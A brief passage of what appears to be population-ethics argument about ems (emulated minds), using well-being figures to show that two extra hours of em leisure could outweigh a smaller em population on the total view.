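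The reply is good because small adjustments could matter a great deal in such a large population. In the example, two more hours of leisure a day raise the world's total well-being by 300 billion, even with 200 billion fewer ems. On the total view, a 1 per cent chance of gaining those two hours would be worth 3 billion, nearly a fifth of the well-being of all 8 billion humans.
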